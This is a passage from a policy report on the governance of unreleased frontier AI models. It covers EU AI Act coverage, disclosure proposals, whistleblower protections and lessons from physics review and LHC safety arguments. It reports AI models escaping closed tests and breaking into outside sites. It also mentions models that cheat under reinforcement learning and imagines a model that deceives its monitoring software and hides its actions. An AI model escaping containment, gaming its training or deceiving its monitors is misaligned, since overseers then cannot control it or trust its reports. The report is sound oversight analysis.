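Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a way to reconcile the provisions. Research and testing before internal deployment would fall outside the Act. The Act would apply once the company put the model to use, unless the company had developed and deployed it for scientific research alone. Heron would be exempt while its makers first tested it, and covered once it started writing code for the company's products. If it only ran AI experiments, its status would depend on whether research meant to produce a better commercial model counts as "scientific". Pistillo's reading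 is plausible, but no court has confirmed it. One of the provisions Pistillo relies on covers a company's own use of a system "in the Union", so a laboratory might avoid that provision by keeping such use in California.

The summer's break-ins have turned this into a practical dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The officials wanted more detail on the break-ins and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission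 spokesperson would say only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

Some lawyers argue that the research exemption protects both companies because the models were being tested. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission's position that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk runs from the start of a model's large pretraining run until its retirement. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether a model that escapes from a closed test is being tested in those conditions.

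The Commission has a stronger case if a model involved was already on the European market or went on sale later, because the legal duties would then clearly cover the model's earlier stages. Its case is weakest for a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, draws a similar distinction for incident reports, arguing that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that companies might not have to report the next one. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a software package site.

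Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, some of its powers suit products better than internal models. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales and demand access to a model. It can also have a model withdrawn from the EU market, but this has no effect on a model that was never on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could say it had shut down one model and now used another. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

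### Three proposals for narrowing the gap

Brinton proposes that laboratories use only publicly released models for their own research. Companies would have to reveal that each research model exists and let outsiders use it. The public would then see the abilities that were speeding up AI development, and rivals would have less reason to race against models they could only guess about. Competitors could study a model's answers and train their own models on them, but the company could keep the model's weights, code and training methods secret.

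Brinton's rule would be hard to apply because a company has to use a model before release, if only to test it, and somebody would have to decide where testing ends and research begins. The rule could also encourage premature releases. If Anthropic had been unable to use Mythos Preview for research without selling it to everyone, it would have had a strong reason to sell it before software makers had repaired the flaws the model found. A model that is too dangerous to release to the public may be reasonably safe with a few vetted employees if the danger is misuse. The rule makes more sense if the danger is that the model deceives its users.

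*Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes an agreement under which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together and require far more disclosure. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes its central mechanism as letting everyone see anything that any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that any AI researcher can run. This includes access to training code, model designs and results showing how performance improves with scale. Weights would stay secure, even from the researchers, and so would customer data.

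Cotra's experience at METR shows what such access would change. For its report on four companies, METR had to justify each question in advance by explaining how it related to misalignment. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people couldn't read, but it couldn't ask for a detailed description of how the company trained the model. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all of them. With open research, outsiders could investigate anything that looked strange, and researchers at rival companies, who know the most, could check that everyone followed the rules.

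Cotra says the plan would essentially wipe out the companies' intellectual property, along with much of the American lead over China. It would also give the leaders' methods to everyone behind them. This would be reckless in a race, and is defensible only if the treaty stops the participants from using what they learn to go faster. Cotra expects a more limited system based on outside auditing.

OpenAI's proposal would result in the least disclosure. In November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits on AI development. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

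Pachocki suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens and assign each possible next token a probability. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If it gave two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is the square root of 1/16, or 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum that companies could not go below without stronger safeguards.

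Rivals would have to disclose one number for each model, measured on the same text. The number would show how strong a rival's pretraining was, but little about how the rival achieved it. Kaplan's reply of 4 December suggests that this much disclosure is tolerable, since it included Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate.

Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. Kaplan also argued that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text. This last objection is serious because the employees in the Axios report blamed reinforcement learning for models that cheat. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore speed up the more worrying part of training while slowing the safer part.

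A perplexity score is more precise than the safety claims that Cotra thought too vague to verify, but an evaluator would still have to measure it on every powerful model a company had, including unannounced ones. A limit based on perplexity could only work if companies told somebody that those models existed.

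## Confidentiality imposed on staff

A laboratory's employees already know which unannounced models it has. The people who described troubling internal models to Axios in November 2026 did so anonymously, and employees who speak openly can face any of four restraints:

| Restraint | What it legitimately protects | How it can silence a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure: a duty to keep the company's secrets | Training methods, weights, customers' data and hazardous findings | The evidence of a danger is often confidential too |
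| Non-disparagement: a promise not to criticise the company | Its reputation, and peace after a settled dispute | The promise covers true statements that reveal no secret |
| Non-compete: a ban on joining a rival for a time | Secrets that a departing employee remembers | People who can't take another job may not resign in protest |
| Compartments: limits on what one team may learn from another | Secrets that a spy or a careless colleague could leak | Nobody sees enough to recognise the danger |

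Non-disparagement clauses are the hardest of these restrictions to justify. Duties of confidentiality already cover secrets, and defamation law covers damaging falsehoods, so these clauses mostly add a ban on honest criticism.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024. The company wanted departing staff to sign an agreement that banned them from criticising it for the rest of their lives and, according to a Vox report quoted by Willison (2024), from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

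Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), values the equity he risked losing at $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI had apparently used such terms since 2017, but people who signed couldn't talk about them. Because Kokotajlo hadn't signed, he was able to describe them in a LessWrong comment on 11 May. Vox published its investigation six days later.

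Sam Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his apology, in which he said of the threat to cancel equity, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the provisions.

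On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI released most of them from the promise not to criticise it, but not those whose agreements bound both sides. OpenAI also promised to drop the clause from its standard exit papers. More than 500 people may have signed, according to a post that AIWI cites, but only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them.

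William Saunders, another former employee, complained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that OpenAI had not said whether it might exclude critics from future equity sales. Equity in a private company is worth little to someone who can't sell it. Former staff also remained bound by the confidentiality duties they had accepted when they joined. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could penalise workers who took concerns to federal authorities, ThePrint reported. The commission has announced no action.

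### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to:

1. stop using agreements that ban criticism about risks, and never punish such criticism through vested equity
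2. give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
3. support a culture in which staff can openly criticise the company over risks
4. not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Companies have gone furthest on the first demand. Anthropic began removing similar terms from its severance agreements that June and said it would not enforce the old ones. AIWI reports that Anthropic received full marks in a January 2026 index for stating that its agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7 out of 10, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored zero. The scores reflect companies' public statements, so a zero doesn't prove that a company silences people. But in July 2026 the Republican senator Chuck Grassley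 was still pursuing Meta over its reported efforts to silence a former employee, Sarah Wynn-Williams (Grassley, 2026).

The second demand is partly met. Several companies have anonymous channels, but they run these themselves. OpenAI clearly rejects the fourth demand. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists media leaks as misconduct. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it still prohibits revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, because the technology is important to national security.

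A reasonable objection to the fourth demand is that the unilateralist's curse would apply, because any one of thousands of employees could decide alone that the other processes had failed. The independent organisation in the second demand would help, since it, rather than the employee, could judge whether the company had dealt with the warning. Companies have mostly not created that option.

### DeepMind's paid non-competes

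Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some departing staff in Britain to non-competes of up to a year while continuing to pay them. Former employees said six months was common, including for people working on Gemini, and that some senior researchers had a year. DeepMind said it used non-competes selectively and that its contracts were in line with market standards. Almost all non-competes are unenforceable in California, where most of DeepMind's American rivals are based.

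A six-month non-compete works much like a six-month embargo on a paper. The researcher still knows the method, but by the time they can use it at a rival, it may be out of date. This is a more precise restriction than a lifelong duty of silence, which is hard for the company to enforce once the researcher is working on the same problem elsewhere.

Paying researchers while they are barred from joining another laboratory makes the restriction fairer, but a year is still a long time to be absent from a field moving this fast. A researcher who thinks DeepMind is careless can't immediately move to a laboratory they trust more. The terms don't forbid a warning, but they make it harder to resign, and a resignation is often how outsiders first hear of a dispute.

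### Tents, locked networks and the security case

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security after accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models through distillation. OpenAI used "information tenting", which limited access to sensitive algorithms and new products to approved staff. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, employees had to check that a colleague was in the same "tent" before discussing the model in a shared office. The company also kept some technology on offline computers, required fingerprint scans to enter certain rooms, and blocked unapproved outgoing connections.

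Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had limited how much data could leave the systems holding its weights and required two people to authorise access to the weights. The limit slows theft because weights are very large files, and the two-person rule means that bribing one employee isn't enough to gain access. OpenAI's 2026 policy also treats bypassing access controls and setting up unapproved communication channels as misconduct.

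Security is a strong reason to restrict employees' access to model weights, but a weaker reason to restrict what they know about risks. If 1,000 employees can copy a model, a foreign intelligence service needs to recruit or hack only one of them, and almost none of them need a copy to do their job. But suppose one team at Heron's maker knows that the model sometimes hides its actions, and another knows that the company is about to let it run experiments unsupervised. Each fact alone may look manageable, so neither team may see the danger of the two together. The Manhattan Project also compartmentalized information, but a laboratory can restrict access to the weights and still tell its staff about the risks. Anthropic does something like this when it shows its complete risk report to a large group of employees.

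### Who California protects

California's SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal think tank LawAI, explains that this category might include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team, and a court may have to decide. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

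The law, as reproduced by FindLaw, protects covered employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules, for example by misleading the public about a catastrophic risk. It also protects those who have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities, even if legal, pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from such a risk. These employees may tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The company may not punish them for doing so or enforce a contract that prevents the disclosure.

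A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise from a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. LawAI points out that a danger to 49 people would not qualify, nor would a cyberattack of any size that a human directed. However, the danger can come from an unreleased model, and once a company has started training one model above the law's compute threshold, its smaller models count too.

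California's general whistleblower statute still protects employees outside the covered group who report a suspected violation of any law, including SB 53. They have no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Neither provision covers contractors or outside evaluators, though laboratories often use them to test models. SB 53 also does not expressly protect anyone who goes to the press, even in an emergency.

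If a covered employee sues over retaliation, they must first show that their report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the kind of dispute in which this rule could matter a great deal. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. But her concerns included child safety, which would probably not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, so the rule might not have helped her.

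The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against an employee, whereas Kokotajlo risked up to $2 million by refusing to sign. A lawsuit by the employee, which can win damages and legal fees, is the more serious deterrent.

### Federal bills and company hotlines

Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees nationwide who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. It would also void agreements that forbid such reports, and would let employees take their cases to federal court. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

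Sayidali and colleagues thought the defence bill gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed version with one from a Senate committee, so the full Senate had apparently not yet passed its own. Political support is also weaker than it looks. In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation cited whistleblowers' accounts in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), but left whistleblower protection out of its minimum demands. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have lobbied against laws containing such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

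For now, many employees depend on their company's own channels. OpenAI lets staff report concerns anonymously, and its policy says they may go to an outside authority, including Congress, without telling the company first. But when someone escalates a safety concern internally, the compliance team mainly checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. An employee who thinks the right people had the right information and still decided badly may not make much more progress through this channel.

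Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. Anonymous reports about its safety framework go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI welcomed Anthropic's promise of internal and external reviews, but noted that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published their policies only in fragments or not at all.

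AIWI also cites figures from the US securities regulator showing that 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. Most whistleblowers report internally first, including 75 per cent of those in successful cases in 2021, so the 95 per cent figure alone is weak evidence that doing so raises the risk of retaliation. The gap between the two figures hints that it might, but they describe different groups of people.

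### A danger that only trade secrets can prove

Suppose an engineer on the safety team at Heron's maker believes that Heron's unreleased successor has learned to deceive the software that monitors it. The only proof is a set of training logs that would also reveal the company's best method.

The engineer can show the logs to a manager or to a colleague with authority to investigate. If the engineer is a covered employee with reasonable cause for concern, SB 53 protects this disclosure, and a compartment rule that prevented it would probably be unlawful. If the company does nothing, the engineer can report to the Attorney General. SB 53's whistleblower section has no exception for trade secrets, so the company could not legally fire the engineer or enforce a non-disclosure agreement over the report.

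The company might still try to sue under trade secret law. A federal immunity in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter protects people who give trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A dangerous model may not violate any law, so the engineer's lawyer would look for a violation, such as a false public statement that the company's monitoring was reliable. SB 53 protects the engineer's job either way, but the immunity, which would apply if there is a violation, may not cover the logs if there isn't.

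A colleague outside the covered group would have less protection. California's general statute protects reports of violations, but the text on FindLaw includes an exception for trade secret information. The federal immunity might stop the company from suing this colleague over the logs, but not from firing them. A contractor has the same problem. Neither could legally break into a restricted folder to get proof, because the immunity doesn't cover unlawful access.

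No version of these rules protects the engineer for giving the logs to a newspaper. According to *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, Grassley's bill wouldn't either, because it would let employees share trade secrets with oversight bodies but not with the public. AIWI wants the bill to protect public disclosure when other reports have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. European Union law already protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, as OpenAI tells its staff there in its policy.

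The engineer's safest course is probably to see an independent lawyer first, then describe the behaviour to the Attorney General without disclosing the method. The engineer can offer the logs if officials need them and agree to keep them confidential. A statement such as "It deceived the monitor in three of 40 runs" is alarming enough to justify an inquiry and would help a competitor very little. If only six people can open the logs, the company may be able to work out who made an anonymous report. LawAI notes that even after a report, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken the law.

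## Review and safety assessment in large physics projects

Physicists on the largest experiments also keep their results from outsiders, but only until their colleagues have finished checking them. The founding treaty of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, requires the laboratory to publish the results of its experimental and theoretical work or otherwise make them generally available (*Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, 1953). The same article of the treaty rules out "work for military requirements".

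CERN has a treaty duty to publish, which it can't change without written acceptance from every member state. Anthropic, by contrast, has rewritten its safety policy many times. CERN's member states also fund it, roughly in proportion to their national income, and its governing Council must publish audited accounts. However, a member state may withhold its own information if it thinks that sharing it would harm its security.

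The rules on publication and military work support each other, because a laboratory that designed weapons could hardly publish everything it learned. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) describes similar commitments elsewhere, including one to peaceful research at an international institute in Dubna, Russia.

### From hidden data to a published paper

CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), smashes protons together at almost the speed of light. ATLAS and CMS are the LHC's two biggest experiments. Each is a detector and a collaboration of thousands of physicists, and the two collaborations compete.

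Symmetry's *Behind the scenes of the CMS experiment’s 1000th paper* follows one team through CMS's review. Hannsjörg Weber, a physicist at Fermilab, and his colleagues were looking for collisions that produce three of the heavy particles called W and Z bosons at once. Their first search wasn't sensitive enough to see the process, but they published the results anyway and then spent nine months on a better search.

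A physicist who can see a small excess of events may keep adjusting the rules for selecting data until the excess grows. The CMS collaboration therefore "blinds" an analysis by hiding the region of the data where a signal would appear. The physicists set their rules using simulations and the rest of the data, and usually at least two independent teams carry out the steps of the analysis. Nobody looks at the hidden region until the collaboration has approved the procedure.

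Weber's team answered questions from its working group and from an internal review committee, which CMS says typically has three members. It saw the signal a few hours after getting permission to unblind the data. It then had to defend the paper to the committee and to the whole collaboration, every member of which received a message inviting comments. Comments from physicists who weren't experts in the subject made the team realise that its results could be interpreted in a misleading way. The review took about four months. CMS then sent the paper to a journal, where anonymous referees reviewed it again.

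ATLAS works in much the same way, as Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues (2020) describe in *A continuous integration and web framework*. An editorial board supports each paper from an early stage, the whole collaboration comments on two successive drafts, and the head of the collaboration or a delegate gives final approval.

Physicists put up with internal review partly because every member of a collaboration signs every paper, so a mistake embarrasses thousands of people. Internal reviewers may share blind spots, but the journal's referees often belong to rival collaborations, according to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020). The ATLAS and CMS experiments can also check each other's findings. Physicists trusted the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson partly because both experiments detected it.

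An AI company's publication review can also take months, but CMS's reviewers look for errors, while a company's reviewers may look for anything that could hurt the business. CMS also approves the method before anyone knows the result. If Heron's maker had to approve its ten office studies, and promise to publish them, before seeing the results, it could no longer publish only the five flattering ones. Its lawyers could still change the wording, as Google's did when they replaced "dangers" with "risks".

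### LIGO's sealed envelope

LIGO is a pair of American detectors built to find gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space-time from events such as colliding black holes. Before anyone had directly detected one, LIGO and its European partner Virgo tested their analysts with fake signals. A few chosen members could secretly disturb the detectors to imitate a wave. They could do this once, several times or not at all, and they put a record of what they had done in an envelope.

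On 16 September 2010 the detectors picked up a fake signal that looked like two black holes merging. LIGO recounts that the scientists knew it might be fake but treated it as real. They alerted telescopes, calculated that random noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years, and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. An independent committee checked the work, and the collaborations voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce. They learned that the signal was fake in March 2011, when they opened the envelope that held the answer in front of 300 people.

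The possibility that a signal was fake also gave scientists a reason to doubt their own judgement. LIGO (2017) explains in a set of slides that a scientist might be tempted to believe in a signal because it could win a Nobel Prize, or to dismiss it to get some sleep. The exercise also exposed two bugs in the software that the testers used to create the fake signal. The bugs had led the analysts to put the source in the wrong part of the sky and mistake a neutron star for a black hole.

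LIGO later stopped using the secret signals. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) reported that the upgraded detectors had used none in their first run, when they made the first real detections, and that LIGO planned none for later runs. LIGO still used test signals that the analysts knew about.

An AI company could copy the method quite cheaply by secretly giving its safety testers a version of Heron trained to hide a dangerous ability and seeing whether they found it. If they missed it, their reassuring results about the real Heron would be much less credible. The company could publish the outcome without revealing how it trains its models. But a planted ability might be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so finding it would be weaker evidence about the testers' skill than missing it.

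### The neutrinos that seemed to beat light

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment, in an underground laboratory at Gran Sasso in Italy, announced that neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed, had apparently travelled faster than light. The team had timed more than 15,000 neutrinos from a beam that CERN produced 730 kilometres away. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. If correct, the result would contradict Einstein's theory of relativity.

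The OPERA physicists put the chance of a statistical fluke at one in a billion, but some wanted more checks before going public. Physics World's *‘Tension’ emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011) reports that a majority voted to release the paper online before peer review and that about ten senior members refused to sign it. One of them, Caren Hagner, objected, "There are so many things that people outside can't check."

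Hagner was right about that. In December the physicists found a faulty optical fibre connection, which no outsider could have detected by reading the paper. It had delayed a timing signal by 73 nanoseconds, making the neutrinos look early. Their main clock had also been running fast. Together, the two faults accounted for an error of about 60 nanoseconds (Reich, 2012, *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*).

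OPERA disclosed the possible faults in February 2012. In March, ICARUS, another experiment at Gran Sasso, used its own timing system to measure seven neutrinos from the same beam and found that they had not exceeded the speed of light. By June, four experiments there had measured speeds consistent with that of light, according to the updates to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011). The collaboration's revised paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011), corrects the earlier result and gives a difference of 6.5 nanoseconds from light's travel time, which is smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

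Two of OPERA's leaders resigned after a majority of its board voted against them, though the vote fell short of the two-thirds needed to remove them. Others asked why the collaboration hadn't done the decisive checks before announcing its result. Still, physicists corrected the mistake within nine months, and nobody was hurt. An AI company that wrongly announced that Heron was safe might not have nine months to correct the mistake, because customers would already be using the model. Other laboratories also might not be able to check the claim, as ICARUS checked OPERA's, because they can't test a model they don't have.

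The one-in-a-billion figure covered only random variation in the data, not the much higher chance that somebody hadn't connected a cable properly. The same problem comes up when physicists calculate the chance that an experiment will destroy the world.

### Four ways to destroy the Earth

Physicists had already faced this kind of question during the Second World War, when they calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Before the LHC started, CERN's management asked for a safety report, which independent experts delivered in 2003, and then for an update. Five physicists, four of them from CERN and one from the Russian Academy of Sciences, wrote the update: *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). They examined four hypothetical dangers:

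| Feared event | What might happen | Main reasons for ruling it out |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum bubble | Empty space falls into a lower-energy state, and the change spreads through the universe | Collisions in nature would have triggered it billions of years ago |
| Magnetic monopole | A particle with a single magnetic pole makes protons and neutrons decay | Monopoles made in nature would have stopped inside the Earth, which is still here |
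| Microscopic black hole | It absorbs matter until it has consumed the Earth | It should decay at once, and if it didn't, certain stars would no longer exist |
| Strangelet | A lump of exotic matter converts ordinary matter into more of itself | Earlier colliders were more likely to make one, and the Moon has survived similar collisions |

Most of these answers rely on cosmic rays, particles from space that constantly hit the Earth, some with more energy than the LHC can produce. Ellis and colleagues calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors over their planned lifetimes, or 2 × 10¹⁷ together. The Earth has therefore undergone the equivalent of the whole LHC programme roughly 100,000 times, and the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface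 area, about a billion times.

A good objection to this is that two LHC beams collide head-on, so something they create could be slow enough to stay in the Earth. A cosmic ray, by contrast, hits a stationary particle, so whatever it creates flies on at great speed and might pass straight through.

Ellis and colleagues gave several reasons why black holes, the risk that worried people most, were not a danger. Theory predicts that tiny black holes evaporate almost immediately through Hawking radiation, although no experiment had observed this directly. If they didn't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. Cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes like these, and the Earth would have stopped them, with no visible harm so far. Neutral ones might escape from the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. If such black holes were dangerous, they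 would have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers still see many of these stars.

### Who checked the safety report

The President of the CERN Council asked the laboratory's Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion on the report. The committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* names the five physicists who studied the report for it, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft. The full committee had 20 members from outside CERN, and CERN says they endorsed the findings unanimously.

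*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, is more critical of the process. The detailed argument about stars came from a paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who was also one of the safety report's five authors. They gave the paper to the safety group before showing it to the public or other scientists. The study also notes that the 2003 report relied on black holes evaporating, while the 2008 report added the evidence from stars. A sympathetic reader would say that the physicists had strengthened their argument, while a suspicious one would say that they had kept the conclusion and looked for a better reason.

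Physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano put it at less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a figure is only the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is right. The real chance also depends on what happens if the argument is wrong:

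P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

Here X is the disaster, A means that the safety argument is sound, and ¬A means that it is flawed. P(X|A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, is the number a safety report gives. P(X|¬A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report claims a risk of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does:

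P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The reader's estimate of the total is about one in a million, a thousand times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so it would still be about one in a million even if the claimed figure were 10⁻⁴⁰.

One chance in 1,000 that a scientific argument is flawed is a fairly moderate estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Errors may be rarer in physics, but hazardous physics experiments have gone wrong too. In 1954, an American nuclear test called Castle Bravo exploded with the force of 15 megatons of TNT instead of the predicted four to eight, because its designers had overlooked one of the reactions.

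A safety argument for an earlier American collider, RHIC, also turned out to have a flaw. It put the risk from strangelets at less than two in a billion per year, in about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of failing. RHIC had already run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Even if planets were constantly being destroyed, anyone alive to think about it would be on one that had survived. Correcting for this gave an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year, so the argument's conclusion was right despite the flaw.

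Ord and colleagues then calculated that if society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure and wanted more analysis before the LHC went ahead.

This is the weakest part of Ord and colleagues' case, because it depends on a number that they agree nobody knows. Even if a safety report contained a mistake, the feared black holes would still need several unlikely things to be true at once, so a physicist could reasonably think that the chance was far below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues would reply that the physicist should write down the reasons so that others can check them.

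Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. But nobody knows of any way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel out.

Several arguments are also better than one if they can fail separately. The black-hole case had three arguments: that the holes decay, that they can't shed their charge, and that the stars have survived. If each independently had a one in 1,000 chance of failing, all three would fail only once in a billion cases. But they came from the same two authors and shared some physics, so the chance of all three failing would be higher, though still much lower than for a single argument.

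### What an AI company could borrow from CERN

The formula applies to any safety case, but it matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that people's estimates of the chance of an AI disaster are far from tiny, but a company's report on its own models may still give a low figure. Suppose Heron's makers claim a risk of one in 10,000. An outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that their argument is flawed, because the science is so young, and a 1 per cent chance of disaster if it is. The outsider's estimate is about 0.21 per cent, 21 times the company's. The company could lower that estimate more by making its argument more reliable than by reducing its own figure.

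An AI company could build its safety case from arguments that back each other up. Each argument that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would not create dangerous black holes was there in case the previous one failed, whereas several claims in Anthropic's August risk report fail if its first claim does. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team assess the risk while another tries to prove the danger is real, with each criticising the other. A company could publish its whole argument too. Most of the people who wrote the LHC safety report worked for the organisation that wanted to switch the machine on, and AI companies have the same conflict of interest. But outsiders could and did attack every step of the report's argument.

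Other parts of CERN's practice depend on who funds the laboratory. Governments pay for it and it has no product to sell, so if a paper spends four months in review, its authors lose at most the credit for being first. A company that delayed Heron for four months would lose sales, and if it published its methods, it might lose customers to a rival.

The LHC is also a single machine that many countries share. CERN could assess its safety once, for everyone, before switching it on. Competing AI companies build many models, so the most optimistic company can go ahead even if all the others wait.

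The biggest difference from AI is that physicists had theories describing what black holes and strangelets would do, so they could list the dangers of the LHC in advance. No comparable theory predicts which abilities or aims a model will acquire in training, so AI safety frameworks rely heavily on testing a model once it exists. AI also has no equivalent of the evidence from cosmic rays.

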